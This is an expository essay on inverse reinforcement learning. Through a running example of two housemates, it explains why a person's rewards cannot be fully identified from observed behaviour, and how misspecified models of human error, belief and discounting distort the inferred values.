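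If the party-lover is rested and stays in for good, she collects 20. If she has guests once, she gets 12 tonight, −9 tomorrow after discounting, and 16.2 from then on, for a total of 19.2. The original Ann had the same two totals. With β at 1, the gap of 0.8 means that each of the three has guests on 31 per cent of her rested evenings.

### How much stays open

For maximum-entropy behaviour, Cao and colleagues prove that potentials account for all of the ambiguity, provided that reward depends only on the state and the action. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with v as its value function:

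r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Ann's policy is compatible with any choice of v. Her reward function contains six numbers, one for each action in each state. Her policy contains only three independent numbers, because in each state the probability of guests fixes the probability of quiet. That leaves three free numbers, one per state. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, which fits her behaviour on the assumption that she never looks beyond tonight.

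*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also allows the reward to depend on the next state. It proves that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour both determine the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the average unchanged. If guests left Ann tired half of the time and ill the other half, her behaviour would depend only on the average of the two rewards, so an observer could raise one and lower the other by the same amount and fit her behaviour equally well.

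Flawless behaviour reveals less about what a person wants than noisy behaviour does. A constant reward and rescaled versions of the true one always fit it, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that one policy can be optimal under two quite different rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit. The observer may choose any values for the states, as long as the best actions achieve those values and every other action falls short by some amount, however large or small.

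Suppose Ann never errs and always stays in, and her rewards for quiet evenings keep their original values. Then guests on a rested evening could be worth anything below 3.8 to her. They could be worth 3.7, so that she only just prefers to stay in, or minus a thousand. In the original example, she has a party on 31 per cent of rested evenings, and the observer can infer from this how strong her preference is, provided her mistakes have exactly the form that the model assumes.

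### The same flat, and a different job

Skalse and colleagues suggest a sensible test for whether ambiguity matters, namely whether all the rewards that fit would lead to the same result in the intended use. If Ann's circumstances stay as they are, potential shaping passes. It takes the same Φ(s₀) off the total for every plan, so it can't change which plan comes out ahead. It also drops out of a sum across people. If Ann's totals are all 10 too low and Ben's are all 4 too high, the score of every joint plan is 6 too low and the ranking stands. (Whether a unit of her reward equals a unit of his is a separate problem, which shaping neither causes nor cures.)

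A mediator can still go wrong by adding Ann's and Ben's rewards for a single evening, because only their totals for whole plans are safe to add. Suppose Ann is rested and Ben would gain 0.5 from having guests tonight. With the original column, their combined reward tonight is 1.5 higher for guests than for quiet. With the homebody column, it is 0.3 higher for quiet, although both columns describe Ann equally well.

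The wider ambiguity that remains even when behaviour is flawless never affects what a machine should do for Ann alone, but it matters when the machine has to weigh her loss from a party against Ben's gain.

If Ann takes the job that starts at noon, guests will no longer leave her tired the next day. A machine using the original column would then recommend inviting people. A machine using the homebody column would compare −0.8 with 0 and always recommend staying in, because the −0.8 includes a penalty for next-day tiredness that no longer applies.

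This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping is harmless in every environment. Shaping is harmless if the observer recalculates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the new next state, but the observer has only the finished numbers and can't tell how much of the −0.8 came from a potential.

If reward may depend on the next state, the observer can infer even less from behaviour. In her old job, Ann never both had guests and woke up rested, so her behaviour contains no evidence about how much she values that combination. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences have changed, a reward function that fitted perfectly before the change can imply any expected reward after it. Assuming that reward depends only on state and action rules this out, but the observer still cannot tell the original Ann from the homebody.

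Economists care about this for practical reasons. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. Nobody can predict the tax's effect from a record of how investors behaved without it, unless they can also infer from the record what investors want from trading. Bargains raise the same difficulty. If Ann and Ben agree that guests will go home at ten, they change the consequences of having guests, but the log of Ann's evenings alone was recorded without that rule.

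### Watching one person in two worlds

An observer who watches Ann both before and after she takes the new job can tell the original Ann, the homebody and the party-lover apart. A rested Ann now wakes up rested whatever she does, so her choice depends only on tonight's reward. The original Ann will now have guests on 73 per cent of rested evenings, the homebody still on 31 per cent, and the party-lover on practically all of them.

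Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in the consequences of their actions, and the two situations differ enough, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates "enough" in terms of potentials. The reward stays ambiguous if the same change to it counts as non-trivial shaping in both environments.

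Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test on the transition tables. When only the discount factor varies, the test subtracts the table for each other action from the table for one chosen action, stacks the results, and counts the independent rows. The count must be one less than the number of states. Ann has three states and her stacked table has two independent rows, so she passes, and two versions of her who differed only in patience would reveal her reward up to a constant.

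It is not obvious where an observer would find the second version. The observer could use a less patient person instead, but would have to assume that both people want the same things, which is no use for finding out how Ann and Ben differ. The observer also has to know how patient each person is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines what happens when the observer doesn't know this. In the paper's main tests, only the true discount factors could account for the experts' behaviour. But in a toy problem with just two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward function that explained both experts' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did poorly on new tasks.

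A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues extend a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues on problems that last a known number of steps. The future matters less to each choice when fewer evenings are left, so the way behaviour changes towards the end shows how much the future influenced earlier choices. If Ann starts out rested and her rewards are the same each evening, three evenings are enough to determine those rewards up to a constant. However, the observer would have to see her go through those three evenings many times and know how much she values ending them rested, tired or ill.

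One kind of ambiguity also remains however much variety there is. Rolland and colleagues show that if some part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of experts will identify the reward. Adding 5 to Ann's reward for every rainy evening, however she spends it, wouldn't change her choices, because she can't make it rain. Her choices therefore can't reveal whether she likes rain. This hardly matters for her own decisions, but it matters more when the estimate goes to somebody who controls what she can't. If traffic noise bothers Ann equally whatever she does in the evening, the city council can't learn this from how she spends her evenings.

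### Letting the learner set the tasks

A learner who can decide which choices a person faces needs to see far fewer of them. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a person who never errs and whose reward for each state lies between −1 and 1. One reference state is worth zero. In every other state the person can stay put or leave for the reference state, and the learner attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying. If she stays, her own reward plus the bonus or penalty must be at least zero, and if she leaves, it must be at most zero. By setting each bonus or penalty to test the midpoint of the possible rewards for that state, the learner halves the range with every choice.

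Seven such tasks are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration shows what she would do in every state.

The method assumes that a person brings the same reward to every task. Amin and colleagues describe a working day in which someone gets coffee, drives to the office and deals with colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but her concern for her health, her finances and her moral principles is the same in all of them. When ordinary life sets the tasks, they can no longer guarantee finding her reward, but they can limit how many serious mistakes a machine acting for her will make before it has learned enough. The limit is on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown quantities in her reward and ε is the loss she will tolerate. This guarantee is good for an assistant but less useful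 to a mediator, who needs to know the quantities themselves.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses among environments. It tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about what is still most uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known (a wrong guess adds further error). The paper's examples are a robotics laboratory that can change an object's weight or friction and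 a simulator that can change the road. In both, altering the environment costs less than hiring the expert.

If no new behaviour is available, researchers can narrow the set of possible reward functions by making assumptions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who walks from A to B may like B or may dislike A. They study rewards that can change over time, which increases the ambiguity because each state then has a free number at each moment instead of just one. Their methods look for the reward function that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. These preferences are statistically reasonable, but they are not evidence about the person, who may well have changed her mind more often than the chosen reward function implies.

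One could also ask Ann to compare stretches of experience. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between stretches of any length, with Boltzmann noise and a known β, remove all ambiguity due to shaping. The stretches must include single evenings and even an empty one, because shaping changes a stretch's total by an amount that depends on where it starts and ends. Comparisons between whole futures would not be enough, because they cannot rule out shaping by a potential that is equal across the possible starting states. It seems a serious problem that Ann must judge an evening with guests without regard to how she will feel the next day. If she marks it down because it would leave her tired, she is again reporting a total that includes what follows the evening.

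### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

All of these results assume that the observer and the agent agree about what actions lead to. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict without that assumption. Their observer sees the agent's decisions and how well things turn out by the agent's own standard, so the goal is not in doubt. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, which is its beliefs about what causes what. The paper assumes that this model is accurate about the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where the observer has watched the agent, and that the agent does whatever is best according to that model.

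Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Among the patients on record, A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The system then treats new patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the earlier patients had without it. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match every figure in the record. In one, A will succeed in 80 per cent of the new patients and B in 20 per cent, while in the other, A will succeed in 40 per cent and B in 80 per cent. The observer can't know which model the system has learned, and so can't rule out either choice.

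The paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which an observer can rule something out. Roughly, the more often the new circumstances occurred in the old record, the easier this is. In the medical example, the record shows only that the system expects the first treatment to do between 40 points worse and 80 points better than the second, so an observer still can't tell which treatment it expects to do better.

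Bellot and colleagues write about AI systems, but their argument applies to any agent that acts on a causal model, as people plausibly do. An observer who knew Ann's reward function exactly could still mispredict what she will do in her first month in the new job, because that also depends on how tired she expects to be.

### Experiments that ordinary life provides

People change jobs, move house and fall ill, and each change puts the same person in a new environment. An observer can learn from the change if they know how it altered the consequences of the person's actions and if the person's reward stayed the same. The second condition is hard to check. If Ann starts inviting people round after her hours change, she may always have liked company, or she may have acquired the taste from her new colleagues. An algorithm that assumes a constant reward will infer that she always liked it.

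The theorems also assume unlimited data in every state, including rare ones. With β at 1, Ann has guests on about 4 in 1,000 evenings when she is ill, so the observer would need some 2,300 such evenings to expect to count ten parties. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two environments are nearly alike in the relevant respects, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

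Researchers can run deliberate experiments when the stakes are small. They could offer Ann £5 to have people over, then £10, and keep raising the offer until she gives in. Nobody can do this with the decision to have a child or leave a marriage, which most people face only a few times and never under conditions an experimenter has chosen. In Shah's thought experiment, a person can be placed in any simulated life. This would supply the missing variety of situations, and it suggests how much variety might be needed to fully identify what a person wants.

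Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that it will never be realistic to remove the ambiguity completely, "except possibly in very narrow domains". That seems right, and two housemates' decisions about their evenings may be close to narrow enough. Ann's estimated totals will correctly rank the arrangements she has already lived with. For something new, such as guests who leave at ten, the housemates would probably learn more from a fortnight's trial than from another year of watching Ann on her own.

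## What happens to the estimate when people make mistakes?

The results about perfect behaviour assume that the observer knows how Ann's rewards turn into choices. Suppose the observer doesn't know that Ann procrastinates. She would enjoy company more than a quiet evening, but inviting people means making phone calls, and on 84 evenings out of 100 she puts them off until it is too late. On the other 16 she chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts, with guests worth 1 more to her than quiet, so she has people round on about 12 of them. Her log contains 88 quiet evenings and 12 with guests, the same as before. An observer who fits the Boltzmann model will again conclude that quiet is worth 2 more to her than guests.

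This estimate has the wrong sign, and watching Ann for longer would only make the observer more confident in it. The estimate for Ben was 1 in favour of guests, so a mediator who adds the two figures will choose a quiet evening, although both housemates prefer guests.

### Habits, missing options and short records

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways that a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about their values. One of their examples is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everybody. He may be in denial about the risks or expect to relapse whatever he does. A reward function that puts a high value on smoking predicts his behaviour very well, both in his present life and in many hypothetical situations. Most people would still say he is addicted, and would not want an AI assistant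 to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

Bob is a harder case than the three Anns, who behaved alike until Ann changed jobs. Steinhardt and Evans argue that even an endless series of hypothetical situations would not lead a standard IRL algorithm to Bob's values. People use what they know about addiction to tell it from a taste, and that knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

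Observers can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If they think she has an option that she doesn't have, they will infer that she strongly wants to avoid it. Suppose Ann's lease bans visitors on weeknights and the observer hasn't read it. About 71 of her 100 evenings were then quiet because of the lease. On the other 29 she chose quiet 17 times and guests 12 times, which gives a preference for quiet of about 0.35 instead of 2.

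It isn't always clear what counts as an action, either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots, one of whom is attacked and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on what went on in his head beforehand. If the researchers use a ready-made program to label the actions in the film, its labels will determine whether the blow counts as an action before the inference starts.

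Long plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could reach 100 per cent, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal can reduce its accuracy to below 99 per cent, and an algorithm that selects models only by predictive accuracy will choose the wrong explanation. The error becomes obvious if a short cut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that she will ignore it.

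One could object that people who work towards a goal do the work differently from people who enjoy it, so the details of their behaviour should favour the right model. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point to a precedent from language modelling. Linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated sentences as strings of words were better at predicting the next word.

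The available records make long plans even harder to detect. Internet companies have short records of many people but few long ones. Short records of different people don't show how each person changes over time. For example, if a candidate gains two points between polls of different voters, 2 per cent of people may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. The few long records mostly cover what people do online, so they might show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam or internship she was reading them for.

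Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The algorithm starts with the disutility of the work set at 1 and has to infer how much she values finishing. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. Under a model in which Alice acts optimally apart from random noise, the estimated probability that she didn't care about the task was very high after six days of waiting. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because under that model only a lot of noise could account for the whole sequence.

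A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose Alice values the work itself at −1 and receives a reward of 20 ten days after doing it, and she divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Working today is worth −1 + 20/11, or 0.82, to her, but working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 20/12, or 1.17. She makes the same comparison every day until the deadline, when she does the work because the alternative is nothing. This model never gave a high probability to Alice not caring.

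### Choices depend on beliefs too

If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted the walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences. Steinhardt and Evans add that an IRL algorithm may infer that a person who keeps forgetting her passwords enjoys resetting them.

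According to Rawat and Rust, an observer who makes no assumptions has to infer a person's rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about where each action leads. For Ann, with three states and two actions, their formula gives 22 unknown numbers, 18 of which are beliefs, but her behaviour supplies only three numbers.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If Ann stays in because she wrongly thinks her friends would turn her down, an observer who assumes rational expectations will mistake her pessimism for a dislike of company.

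If the reward is known, an observer can also infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server wants only to win the game. They fixed the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing and placed some restrictions on the form beliefs could take. They could then infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. Few choices outside sport have such an obvious objective, so an observer usually has to make assumptions about either beliefs or preferences to learn about the other.

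Even a correct account of people's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values from their choices. In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen criticised revealed preference theory using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who keep quiet because their moral code requires it will choose as if each cared about the other's sentence. Anyone who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that they do care, which may be wrong even though neither prisoner is mistaken about any fact.

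### Five explanations of a quiet evening

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their errors, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help. An observer therefore has to choose a model of error instead of inferring it from the same behaviour as the reward.

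One model represents a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases, turns the reward function into a policy π, so p(R) = π. Suppose an observer already knows the environment and all of π, and so has nothing left to learn from watching. The observer still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the policy.

The first step of the proof shows that no reward function can be ruled out. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it is given, so every reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

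Many of these combinations are silly, but some are worth spelling out. Take the Ann who gets tired after having guests and stays in every evening:

| Planner | Reward function | What Ann is like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-run reward | The original one (2, 3, 0, −1) | She likes company when rested but thinks about tomorrow |
| Minimises long-run reward | The original one with every sign reversed | She always does what is worst for her |
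| Maximises tonight's reward | 1 for quiet, 0 for guests | She wants exactly what she does |
| Minimises tonight's reward | −1 for quiet, 0 for guests | She dislikes every evening she chooses |
| Stays in whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

The second and fourth rows work because two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that acts as p would on the negative of any reward, then −p(−R) = p(R). So a person who always takes the best action for a goal behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always takes the worst action for it.

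An observer can often remove the ambiguity from potential shaping by watching the person in another environment. Watching Ann in her new job would not remove this ambiguity, because a planner that minimises reward can minimise it there too. The possible loss is also much larger. Mindermann and Armstrong use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a machine does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. Suppose only tonight matters and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A machine that arranges a quiet evening could lose Ann 2 units of reward, and one that tosses a coin to decide could lose her 1 on average. No other plan guarantees a smaller average loss.

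The usual remedy for this kind of result in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward turns any such program into one that outputs Ann's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the last three rows of the table take very little code to build from the policy. The third, for example, needs only "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else". These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

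It makes no difference if the shortest description of Ann's behaviour is a list of her real goals and weaknesses, because the program for the third row can contain that list, run it to find out what she does, and award 1 point for that behaviour.

The proof holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take little code. Some such condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the right answer is written "0". Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this from psychological research on bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have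 to contain the size of every such effect for the person in question. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in different ways, and some participants in a study of choices between gambles changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. Describing the right pair therefore requires information about whoever is judging Ann, and her behaviour does not contain that information.

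The conjecture seems plausible, but much of the problem does not depend on it. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what Ann wants from its exact opposite.

### What the observer has to add

Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To infer reward from behaviour, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely rewards or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that no observation could supply. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing Ann's behaviour under a given reward function is an average over all the planners she might have, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding how likely each planner is.

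The Boltzmann model gives all of the probability to one planner, which is an extreme way to make this decision. It excludes the Ann who always does what is worst for her, but also the Ann who puts off phone calls. Mindermann and Armstrong hope for something in between, with weak assumptions about the planner and the reward and enough data to determine the rest.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss one candidate, the idea that people's choices come closer to their values when they put more effort into choosing, for example by thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options first. An observer who accepted this would give more weight to what Ann writes in her diary on Sunday than to what she does when she is tired at six o'clock on Tuesday. Steinhardt and Evans consider it challenging to turn such ideas into algorithms that work safely.

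Another proposal treats biases as the best that a brain with limited computing power could do in the environment where humans evolved. This would give the observer a principled way to decide which planners are likely. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

People evidently use some assumptions of this kind already. They constantly attribute motives and lapses to each other, and they often agree, which would be surprising if each chose freely among all the compatible explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The theorem is therefore less discouraging than it first appears, since it rules out only an observer who makes no assumptions, and no existing method works that way. In practice the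 observer's assumptions will be partly wrong, and the error may or may not ruin the estimate.

### How wrong can the model be?

Some errors are harmless for some purposes. An observer who assumes the wrong β, for example, misjudges how strong Ann's preferences are but still recommends the best course of action for her.

More generally, the Boltzmann model assigns the highest long-run value in each state to the action that the person takes most often there. If her most frequent action is the best one for her in every state, the observer will recommend the right policy, even if her mistakes follow a very different pattern from the one the model assumes. If it isn't, the recommendation will be wrong, as it is for the procrastinating Ann. So as long as Ann's circumstances stay the same, an observer who uses this model can advise her against occasional lapses but can never advise her to change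 a habit.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which wrong models of a person's behavior still lead to an equivalent reward function. They confirm that the Boltzmann model identifies the best policy whenever the person's most frequent actions are the best ones. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer can then be wrong only about β. A model that assumes perfect optimality is less robust to error, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead.

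The example of tired Ann shows what can happen when an observer assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose her real discount factor is 0.4, so she invites people whenever she is rested and spends the next evening recovering. An observer who knows her other rewards but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that guests on a rested evening are worth at least 3.8 to her, because otherwise such a patient person would stay in. Their actual worth to her is 3. If Ann regrets her impatience and wants a machine to plan for her at 0.9, one that relies on the observer's estimate will keep arranging parties. With her actual rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, that plan is worth a total of 15.8, compared with 20 for staying in.

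Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward function is equivalent to the right one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far apart the two are, and whether a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They represent the reward function as a list of parameters, θ, and measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

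Their first theorem concerns problems in which actions vary continuously, like the position of a volume dial. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and would be likely to produce that record. Yet this person's real reward parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

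Hong and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to a volume dial with settings from 0 (silent) to 1 (loud). The observer sees Ann set the dial to 1 and infers that she likes loud music. She actually likes silence, but she has an odd weakness for a tiny range of settings around 1 and is far more likely to choose them than the observer's model predicts. The range is so narrow that the real and assumed probabilities of her choices hardly differ overall, but the one observation falls inside it.

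A quirk that coincides exactly with the recorded data is not very likely, as Hong and colleagues point out themselves. Their second theorem excludes such cases by a condition called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. As an intuition, they suggest that raising the reward of chocolate should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. When the condition holds for both the real behaviour and the model,

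E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred list of parameters, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the states the person visits. As the model improves, the largest possible error in the reward shrinks in proportion.

The condition can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues construct a grid of nine squares in which moving up is best if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The procrastinating Ann, who is not a contrived example, violates the condition as well. However much she wants company, her chance of a quiet evening never falls below 84 per cent, so the curve levels off where it should fall ever more steeply.

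For two common biases, Hong and colleagues also limit how large D can be. If a person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. This shows that D goes to zero as the observer's guess about γ improves, but it says little about how large D is likely to be. For the tired Ann, with a real discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 60, when the actual figure is below 0.01.

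Hong and colleagues then measured the error in practice, starting with three simulated worlds, each a grid of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 3, which the algorithm had to infer, and a nearer stopping point earned 1. Lava trapped anyone who stepped on it, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal past the lava. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

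The results were similar in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad and the algorithm infers where the pad is. Hong and colleagues simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines and pilots who had not finished learning to fly. They also recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm's model of the player started as a nearly optimal pilot, and Hong and colleagues gradually mixed in more of the imitation. As they did, the estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin it.

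This is encouraging, but the experiment's conditions were favourable. The unknown reward was a single number, and Hong and colleagues could move the model straight towards the real behaviour because they already had a copy of it. Researchers who study people's values do not know in which direction to move their model. They also cannot measure D, because it compares the person with the model at the *true* reward. The Boltzmann model fits the procrastinating Ann's log perfectly if quiet is worth 2 more to her than guests. At her real reward, it would have predicted 27 quiet evenings instead of 88, but an observer could work this out only by already knowing that reward, which is what IRL is meant to estimate.

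### Learning the mistakes along with the reward

If a wrong model of error does so much harm, the observer could try to learn a better one. The earliest attempts allowed for specific biases. In a 2016 paper, Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, as in the simulation of Alice. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues allowed for the demonstrator having wrong beliefs about how the world works, and found that learning those beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate.

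Mistakes can even improve the estimate if the observer knows the person's bias. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan, in which an observer who knew how a person was irrational could infer more about her reward than if she had behaved optimally. This fits the earlier result that flawless behaviour doesn't show how strong a preference is.

This approach works only for biases that the researchers have thought of. In 2019 Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to learn the planner, whatever biases it might contain. They represented it with a neural network whose structure is suited to planning. One of their algorithms learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. The other, which had no known rewards, started from an optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the reward together to fit the behaviour,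 on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

They tested both algorithms on simulated biases in simple environments. On average, the algorithms did better than methods that assume either perfect or Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Most of the gain came from robustness, as the algorithms tended to do about as well as the better of those two assumptions for each bias. Surprisingly, the algorithm without known rewards sometimes did better than the one with them. Both lost a lot of accuracy because the neural network was an imperfect planner.

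The theorem about minus signs applies here too, since a planner that minimises the negative of the reward would have fitted the behaviour just as well. In the experiments, the algorithm avoided that solution when it started from an optimal planner, though Shah had no compelling explanation for this. Hong and colleagues concluded from the study that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge, which seems fair. The study also shows that a mild normative assumption can work. However, its biases were simulated, and real ones may not leave people close to optimal in the sense that the algorithm requires.

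### Imperfect demonstrators in 2026

Researchers have recently studied what an observer can infer from a weaker assumption about each person, or from several people who fail in different ways. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how much each demonstrator loses by erring, without modeling how people err. The observer rules out every reward function under which at least one demonstrator would have lost more than that limit. A tight enough limit also solves the problem of reversed signs, because a person who does nearly as well as possible under one reward function does nearly as badly as possible under its negative.

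Their main test uses a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals, each of which transports the traveller somewhere else. The simulated demonstrators know about some of the portals and ignore the rest. Kim and colleagues measure how far the best route falls short of optimal under the inferred reward, so that 0 is a perfect score:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
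| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

None of the demonstrators in the last two rows is any good. Maximum entropy learns almost nothing from the nineteen additional demonstrators, because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of them do the wrong thing at most portals. The feasible-set method learns a little from what each demonstrator does know.

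In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on their answers, then checked how often it scored a correct answer above one with a single mistake. With maximum entropy training, the model did this 32 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. With the new method, it averaged 70 per cent, and the rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with all five.

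However, the method requires someone to supply the limits. Where they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. In Ann's case, she spent 88 evenings quietly and 12 with guests. Kim and colleagues use non-negative rewards that add up to 1. If quiet is better by some amount, she loses an average of 12 per cent of that amount per evening. If guests are better, she loses an average of 88 per cent of it. A limit of 0.1 on the average loss therefore allows anything from a preference of 0.83 for quiet to one of 0.11 for guests.

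Now suppose Ann is procrastinating, and guests are worth 1 to her and quiet 0. She loses 0.88 per evening, so a limit of 0.1 excludes her true reward function. Raising the limit to 0.88 allows it, but also allows every other reward function. The method works well when many people make different mistakes in pursuit of the same goal, but it can't do much when one person keeps making the same mistake. The observer can't solve this by using Ben's evenings too, because he may want something else.

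Demonstrators may also differ in how far ahead they look. Tests with unknown discount factors have shown that several combinations of patience and reward can explain the same expert behaviour. But Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof that behaviour determines a person's discount factor if her beliefs match the actual probabilities and her rewards satisfy certain restrictions. An observer can therefore learn how far ahead Ann looks only by assuming more about what she believes and wants.

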